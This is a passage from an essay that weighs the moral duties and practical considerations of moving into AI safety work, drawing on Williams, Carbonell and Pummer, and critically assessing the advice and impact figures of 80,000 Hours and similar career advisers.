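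The pond also raises a problem for the view that people owe only their fair share. If ten children are drowning and nine of the ten bystanders walk away, the last one has done her share after pulling out one child. Hardly anyone thinks she may then go home. Cholbi objects that other people's selfishness shouldn't increase what she owes. The extra burden would be unfair to her, but leaving would be much worse for the nine children still in the water. Exhaustion or danger might excuse her from another rescue, but the behaviour of the people who left does not. A fair share is therefore more convincing as a minimum than as a limit on what a person owes.

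### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams made a different objection in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples about the research and will probably pursue it with more zeal.

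Utilitarians think people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, so they would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons would probably be developed more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

Williams objects that people build their lives around certain commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of them. A utilitarian can account for George's misery by counting it in the total, but treats his opposition as one preference among many, which he must set aside if a stranger's plans change the total. Williams calls this an attack on a person's integrity, because it separates what George does from his own convictions. Utilitarianism also makes George as responsible for what the rival would do as for what he does himself.

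Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can accept that George should take the job. They may call his reluctance squeamish, since the people the weapons might kill would surely prefer a reluctant chemist to a keen one. Or they can point out that the job might damage George's health or marriage so badly that refusing would have better results. Williams replies in *Against Utilitarianism* that if George would suffer only because he thought he had done wrong, a utilitarian should consider the feeling irrational and give it little weight.

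MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but thinks many people who cite their integrity have misunderstood their own commitments. Someone who refuses to work for an oil company because she cares about the climate may be mistaken if the salary would let her do more to protect it. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but used his pay to support Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing the job would have.

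The same reply might apply to George. If he mainly wants fewer people to die from chemical weapons, he could serve that goal by taking the job and working slowly, though he might have to deceive his employer. But if he is committed to having no part in making such weapons, taking the job would violate that commitment however much it benefited other people. The example gives good reason to think George is permitted to refuse, but much less reason to think he would be wrong to accept.

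A researcher who objects to AI companies because of the harm they may do is in a similar position to George if someone tells her that a less careful person will otherwise take the safety job. The engineer has less in common with him. Nobody is offering her work she considers wrong, and liking her job at a bank well enough isn't the kind of commitment Williams had in mind.

### Duties that come with a skill

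If a man collapses on a station platform and the only bystander doesn't know how to resuscitate him, she has no duty to do it. But if she takes a first-aid course that day and another man collapses on her way home, she has a duty to resuscitate him. Carbonell (2013) applies this idea, that learning a skill can create a duty to use it, to whole careers in *What We Know and What We Owe*.

Roz is the best surgeon in her region at repairing a rare heart defect in children. She isn't burnt out, but she would like to leave medicine and study French literature. Without her, some children might die on the way to distant hospitals. Carbonell thinks Roz has a duty to stay, although someone who had studied French literature from the beginning would have had no duty to become a surgeon.

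On this account, a skill creates a duty when the other moral reasons to act are nearly decisive and only the skill is missing. The duty is probably stronger when the skill is rare. It can lapse if fulfilling it would seriously damage a person's health, finances or family. Roz may also leave without blame if she finishes the operations already booked and then either moves to work of about equal moral value or finds a comparable surgeon to replace her.

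Carbonell doesn't think people have a duty to acquire a skill just because it would let them help. By the time they had learned it, a machine might be able to do the job, and there are countless other skills they could learn. Trainees have a duty to use what they know only if no fully trained person is available and helping wouldn't stop them from finishing their training.

The table applies these rules to people with different amounts of training in machine learning.

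| Person | What the skill obliges them to do |
|---|---|
| A graduate who improves film recommendations | Probably nothing in particular, because many others have the same skill and want the safety jobs |
| One of three people who can detect a certain kind of tampering, when a company finds signs of it | Help with the investigation, but not necessarily change career |
| The only person at a nonprofit who can run its tests | Train a successor before leaving, or move to work that is about as valuable |
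| A student halfway through a doctorate | Help in an emergency if no expert can, but not abandon the degree |

The engineer knows little machine learning, so on Carbonell's view she has no duty to study it. Studying it could give her new duties, but only if her skills turned out to be scarce and badly needed.

Most safety researchers have a weaker duty to stay than Roz does. Roz knows from experience that children with this defect will keep arriving and that she can save them. A safety researcher may not know whether her work reduces the risk at all, so the reasons for doing it, leaving her skill aside, are rarely close to decisive.

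### Able but unwilling, or willing but unsuited

Some people would be excellent at safety research but don't want to do it. In *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, Pummer considers someone who would give up even less by choosing a career that helps others. She could spend decades in medicine or in music and would enjoy them equally. Medicine pays much more, so it would make her better off overall, and she would save many lives. Pummer thinks it is still morally permissible for her to choose music.

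He explains this with two kinds of reason. A requiring reason counts towards making an act a duty, while a permitting reason only makes it acceptable to do something else. The lives she could save give her a strong requiring reason to choose medicine. But the two careers offer very different things worth having, so she also has a strong permitting reason to choose for herself. This permitting reason is stronger the more the careers differ and the more she cares about what is distinctive about the one she prefers.

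The permission disappears if the options hardly differ for the person choosing. Pummer imagines a woman choosing between two careers that are identical for her, except that she wears red-tinted glasses in one and green-tinted glasses in the other. She doesn't care about the colour, but only the career with green glasses saves lives, so she must choose that one.

A gifted programmer who would rather teach children or write novels can turn down safety research without doing wrong. An engineer would find it harder to justify refusing a security job in her own city with similar tasks, the same salary and equally pleasant colleagues as her current job. If she believed the work would help, she would need a reason to refuse, such as an equally useful plan of her own.

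A right to refuse doesn't mean the programmer should feel entirely comfortable refusing. In *Why Me?*, Buss (2024) believes people are often permitted to put their own interests first, but asks how well this fits with an ideal of human solidarity. If the programmer chooses to write novels, she can still give some money or time to the problem.

Other people very much want to work on AI safety but would be no good at it. They have no duty to do work they can't do, so they wrong nobody by failing to get a job, however guilty they feel. They may keep applying if they are honest about their abilities, because employers can turn them down. But someone who knows that she is doing a job badly and that a better candidate would take it can't count keeping it as her contribution. Cholbi suggests that people who can't find a suitable job do their share by volunteering or donating. A schoolteacher who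 would be hopeless at research could contribute the equal share from the earlier example by donating $1,000 a year.

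## What do career advisers recommend, and how reliable is their advice?

The engineer can get free help from 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact, and Karnofsky has published career advice. All three advise her to look for work she could be very good at, but they disagree about how quickly she should move. There is little evidence about what happens to people who follow their advice.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems

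80,000 Hours (2026) explains in its public strategy that it compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. One common way to combine them is

good done by one more person = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more people) × (% increase in people from adding one)

The three terms measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. One newcomer enlarges a field of 5,000 people by 0.02%, but a field of 5 million by 0.00002%. To make up for that difference, the bigger field's problem would have to be 1,000 times as important or as tractable.

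80,000 Hours compares the few thousand people working on AI safety with the millions working on conventional social issues. This makes AI safety look more neglected than a fair comparison would, because those millions are spread over many problems and someone choosing a career would join only one. Some of those problems may be as neglected as AI safety.

The ranking also depends on moral views. 80,000 Hours cares about the wellbeing of people, animals and possibly digital minds, and thinks improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things anyone can do. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could accept all its factual claims and still rank the problems differently.

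In early 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Its job board still lists posts in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but it relies more on outside evaluators for these and may miss less established employers. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that people who expect powerful AI to arrive later, or who valued its wider coverage, might disagree. It says it would change course if it stopped thinking AI was the most pressing problem, but this may be difficult because it now lists an "AI-focused internal culture" among its top values.

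### What it tells different readers

80,000 Hours' website and Todd's book *80,000 Hours*, published in May 2026, give different advice to different people.

| Reader | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Works at a leading AI company | Use that influence soon, by raising concerns inside or taking the expertise to a government or nonprofit |
| Holds public office or has a large audience | Speak about AI while public opinion is still forming |
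| Works in law, finance, education or security | Learn about AI risk and help the profession respond to it |
| Has run an office, hired people or handled the press | Consider operations or communications at an AI safety organisation |
| Isn't drawn to AI | Use the book's methods to compare other problems, and think about how AI will affect them |

Todd told 80,000 Hours that someone without a background in AI could get into operations, communications or policy within a couple of months. Some people do, but the experienced career changers described earlier found it much harder. Todd's example of a successful change is Jess Whittlestone, who moved from philosophy through public policy to become head of AI policy at a British think tank. Readers hear about her because she succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and failed.

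The book begins with job satisfaction. In *What makes for a dream job?*, Todd argues against following a passion. In a survey of 500 Canadian students, almost 90% said their greatest passion was for music, art or sport, but under 3% of Canadian jobs were in those fields. Todd recommends looking for engaging work that helps others and suits one's abilities, with supportive colleagues and no serious drawbacks such as a long commute or an insecure contract. Freedom, variety, clear tasks and feedback make work engaging, and they correlate with job satisfaction about twice as strongly as a match with one's interests does.

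Many AI safety jobs do badly on two of these criteria. Researchers get little feedback on whether they have reduced the risk, and fellowships last only a few months. So the engineer could reasonably cite the book's first chapter against some of the jobs its author recommends.

### Wait for a great fit, or start now?

Karnofsky's list of useful jobs on his blog Cold Takes, *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, resembles 80,000 Hours' list, but he is especially keen on security. He finds it plausible that one more good person in security would help as much as one more in alignment research, and thinks security is easier to enter because people outside AI can teach it.

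He thinks it is bad to rush into a job that is only a mediocre fit, and that people should, if necessary, stay out of AI while they build skills and wait for a great fit. Meanwhile, they can save money and prepare their families for a change, so they can move when the right job appears.

Karnofsky also advises against a heroic attitude. He recommends finding a nice job and working about as hard as one would anywhere else. When sceptics ask why anyone who believes AI could end the world still has hobbies, he answers that how much good people do depends on which job they choose, how good they are at it and how good their judgement is, and that total commitment damages judgement and mental health. He bases this advice on people he has observed, and nobody has tested it.

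Karnofsky wrote this while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. At the time, he thought there was a bit more than a 10% chance that AI would automate scientific research within about 15 years. Many forecasters now expect this to happen sooner, which increases the downside of waiting.

Suppose the engineer could start a job now in which her fit would be 0.8, or wait a year for one in which it would be 1.5. If the better job doesn't appear, she takes the mediocre one a year late. As before, assume work loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. If only the next three years matter, she needs to be at least 80% sure of getting the better job to justify waiting. If the next ten years matter, a one-in-three chance is enough. She also has less reason to wait if she could take the mediocre job and leave when the better one came up.

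One person whom 80,000 Hours interviewed anonymously went further than Karnofsky. This person would rather see someone become world-class at an unimportant job than be an "okay" AI safety researcher, because AI companies and governments seek out people at the top of their fields. But the interviewee thought that getting there takes at least five years of very hard work, and often ten to twenty. That is a poor plan for anyone who expects AI to take over research by 2030. The same person advised, "Don't pick a job because a website told you to pick the job," and 80,000 Hours deserves credit for publishing that.

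BlueDot Impact recommends its own course as a next step for beginners. Probably Good, another careers nonprofit, covers a wider range of causes, so it would suit the engineer better if she hasn't yet decided that AI is the problem she wants to work on.

### How advisers count career changes

80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reported 107 significant plan changes by the end of 2013. It defined a significant change as a 20% shift in someone's plans that was plausibly due to 80,000 Hours. More than 60 of the 107 came from a survey.

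In an early survey, 80,000 Hours asked people whether it had caused them to change their career plans significantly, and told them to be "brutally honest". Of the 205 people who answered, 66 said yes. Most also wrote a few sentences about their plans before and after, and staff used these to decide which changes to count, though they admitted that their judgements could be biased. In a later survey, described in 80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes*, 85 of 218 people said yes.

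People who like the advice are more likely to fill in the survey, so these percentages don't apply to readers in general. The question is also hard to answer honestly, because people would have to know what they would have done otherwise. For example, the engineer might speak to an adviser, later join a security team at an AI company, and answer yes because she liked the adviser. But she had already read about Coxon's resignation and taken a course, and a friend had sent her the job advertisement. If someone asked whether she would have applied without the call, she might say that she probably would have, a few months later.

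By 2018, 80,000 Hours was scoring each change in someone's career plans by its estimated impact. The *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* reported over 130 changes with a score of 10. The organization was now aiming for changes with a score of 100, which donors and researchers typically valued at more than $1 million in extra donations. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people behind the top changes and asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for the organization. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two, according to the organization's *Our mistakes* page.

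80,000 Hours then found that five changes with a score of 100 no longer met its standard. Removing them lowers the total as much as removing fifty changes with a score of 10, so the total depends on a few interviews. It also realised that when it had sped up someone's move, it hadn't properly subtracted the skills they would have gained by moving later.

Other advisers have had similar trouble. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people change careers, recently removed a few career changes from its figures because they had never happened.

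Several organisations can also claim credit for the same career change. In a 2022 survey of 80,000 Hours users, 59% said that the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced their plans too. Suppose the engineer needed both a course and a call to leave the bank. Each organisation can truthfully say that she wouldn't have left without it, so together they claim two career changes where there was one. If either would have been enough, she would have left without the other, so neither organisation can claim the change, even though together they made the difference. Adding up the claims of every programme in the field could therefore give a total that is far too high or too low.

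### Evidence that doesn't rely on memory

Employers can report some effects more reliably than the people they hire can. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 candidate searches for employers. It knows of 24 hires, about one for every 20 searches, in which its search made some difference. In 15 of them, the employer hired someone who hadn't applied and whom it wasn't otherwise considering. This is good evidence that the search changed who got the job, but it doesn't show that the person hired was much better than the runner-up.

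For its *Half-year update* covering late 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 91 organisations about its job board and learned of around 181 new placements. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. Some of those candidates would surely have found the advertisement elsewhere, but 80,000 Hours also thinks there are many placements it doesn't hear about.

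The advising calls are harder to judge because advisers choose the most promising applicants, who would probably do better than the others even without a call. In 2024, 9,444 people applied and advisers held 1,317 calls, which the people advised rated 6 out of 7 for usefulness on average.

A randomised trial would solve this problem, and Animal Advocacy Careers has run two, both with plans registered in advance. One tested one-hour calls much like those at 80,000 Hours, and the other tested a nine-week online course. The organisation took the results as tentative evidence that both services helped, but warned that problems with the method prevented firm conclusions. Both trials concerned careers in animal advocacy, so the results might not apply to AI safety.

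80,000 Hours has enough applicants to run its own trial. It could offer calls to a random half of the people who only just qualify. If 10% of them would enter the field without a call and 15% with one, the trial would need about 700 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The calls would take up about half a year of its advisers' time, and some stronger candidates would have to wait. Finding out whether the service works seems worth that time and delay.

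Even a successful trial wouldn't show that the new careers do any good. Nobody can measure that, so advisers assume that moving into a recommended job is an improvement, which isn't always true. Before 2019, for example, an adviser at 80,000 Hours was too relaxed about the dangers of some biological research. The advisee published work in that area to advance their career, and later regretted it because the work might help someone build a dangerous technology.

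### When readers take the list too literally

80,000 Hours has repeatedly had to correct what readers took from its advice. Some were confused about earning to give and replaceability. Its writing on career capital also led some readers to favour consulting, which 80,000 Hours rarely considered the best start for someone focused on its top problems. When it said there were "talent gaps", some people assumed that any able person would find a job easily.

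The requirements have changed too. In early 2018, experts told 80,000 Hours that a safety researcher should be able to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. By the end of that year, 80,000 Hours wrote in its guide that the top ten was enough. An engineer who believed the earlier advice might have given up on a career that 80,000 Hours now considers open to some people with no background in machine learning.

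*Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make* (80k After Hours, 2023) lists taking 80,000 Hours' rankings too seriously as the first mistake. A general ranking can't account for how well each job would suit the engineer, and it favours jobs its writers know about. In 2019, 80,000 Hours admitted it hadn't made clear enough that there were valuable jobs outside effective altruism organisations, and it added many more of them to its job board. Jobs that aren't on the board may still be useful.

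### Who benefits from another applicant?

80,000 Hours advertised 5,498 vacancies on its job board in 2024, and readers clicked on them 961,519 times. It knows of 142 people who found a position through the board that year. Even if the true number was three times as high, which 80,000 Hours considers possible, there were about 2,300 clicks for each person who found a position. Most clicks don't lead to an application, but employers told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that they were getting more weak candidates from the board than the year before.

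The usual reply is that employers need a large pool to find the few people they want. That is true, but the employer gets most of the benefit while the applicants spend the time. Suppose publicity brings in 100 more applicants, who each spend 20 hours applying, or about one working year in total. If the employer then hires someone 30% better than it otherwise would have, who stays for three years, it gains the equivalent of 0.9 years of work. The 99 rejected applicants might object, but an adviser who cares only about reducing AI risk should still publicise the job, because most of the hours spent applying wouldn't have gone to AI safety anyway.

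Advice that is good for the field can therefore be bad for the person who receives it. 80,000 Hours says it chooses whom to help by how much impact it expects to have through them. The engineer has reason to remember this when an adviser encourages her to apply for something she is unlikely to get.

### One funder and a small circle

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, had given 80,000 Hours over $20 million by 2025, more than any other donor, according to the encyclopedia entry *80,000 Hours*. 80,000 Hours discloses the connection and says that grants fund most of the organisations on its job board.

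There is no sign that Coefficient tells advisers what to say, and it has no reason to want unsuitable people to apply. Its own analyst exposed the inflated figures from 2018. But Coefficient and 80,000 Hours both think AI is among the most important problems, so neither is well placed to notice if that is wrong. If a course, a career adviser and an employer all depend on the same few donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

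Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes AI safety as a field in which funders, researchers and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners. METR, for example, has hired people who used to work at Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. Defenders reply that these ties save time. Alex Altair, who recently hired for a research team, says hiring someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. The field also had to build its own institutions, partly because most academics dismissed it until recently.

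Everyone a newcomer asks may recommend the same fashionable subject. Many trainees have gone into mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that studies a model's internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers. Google DeepMind has also cut back some of its work on the subject. Even if Hendrycks is wrong, a student who had heard his criticism could have prepared for more than one kind of job.

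Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, so its funding doesn't prevent criticism. Outsiders also get hired, since about half of the people hired for posts that 80,000 Hours tried to help fill were never in its database.

### How to use the advice

The engineer should rely on advisers most for facts they are well placed to know, such as which employers are hiring, what those employers test for and who would talk to her. She should also check the date of anything she reads. 80,000 Hours stopped updating its list of mistakes in early 2023, and it admits that its review of the following two and a half years is more positive than a longer review would have been. So she will find less self-criticism about its recent focus on AI than about its earlier work.

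Before a call with a career adviser, someone considering AI safety work could write down what she expects to do over the next year and how likely she is to apply for each job she has in mind. If her plans change after the call, she can check whether the adviser gave her a new fact or reason, or only made her more enthusiastic. She can also ask when the adviser last told someone with her background to stay where they were, and why.

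Almost everyone who knows her well or knows the field has some stake in her decision. Her manager at the bank wants to keep her, and her parents may not want her to move. She can work around this by asking people with different stakes, and asking each only about what they know.

| Question | Whom to ask | What might bias the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI employers might hire her? | An adviser at 80,000 Hours | Wants the field to grow |
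| Is she good at security? | A security manager at another company who has seen her work | Very little, unless the manager hopes to hire her |
| What is the work like after the first year? | Someone who has left AI safety | May want to justify leaving |
| Is AI the right problem for her? | Someone who takes the risk seriously but chose to work on something else | May want to defend that choice |
| Could she return to banking in two years? | Someone who hires engineers for banks | May not know how AI will change those jobs |

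The security manager is probably the most useful person on the list, because the manager can tell her if her work is poor, and an adviser who has never seen it can't. If the manager would hire her, she has good evidence of her ability and perhaps another job to fall back on.
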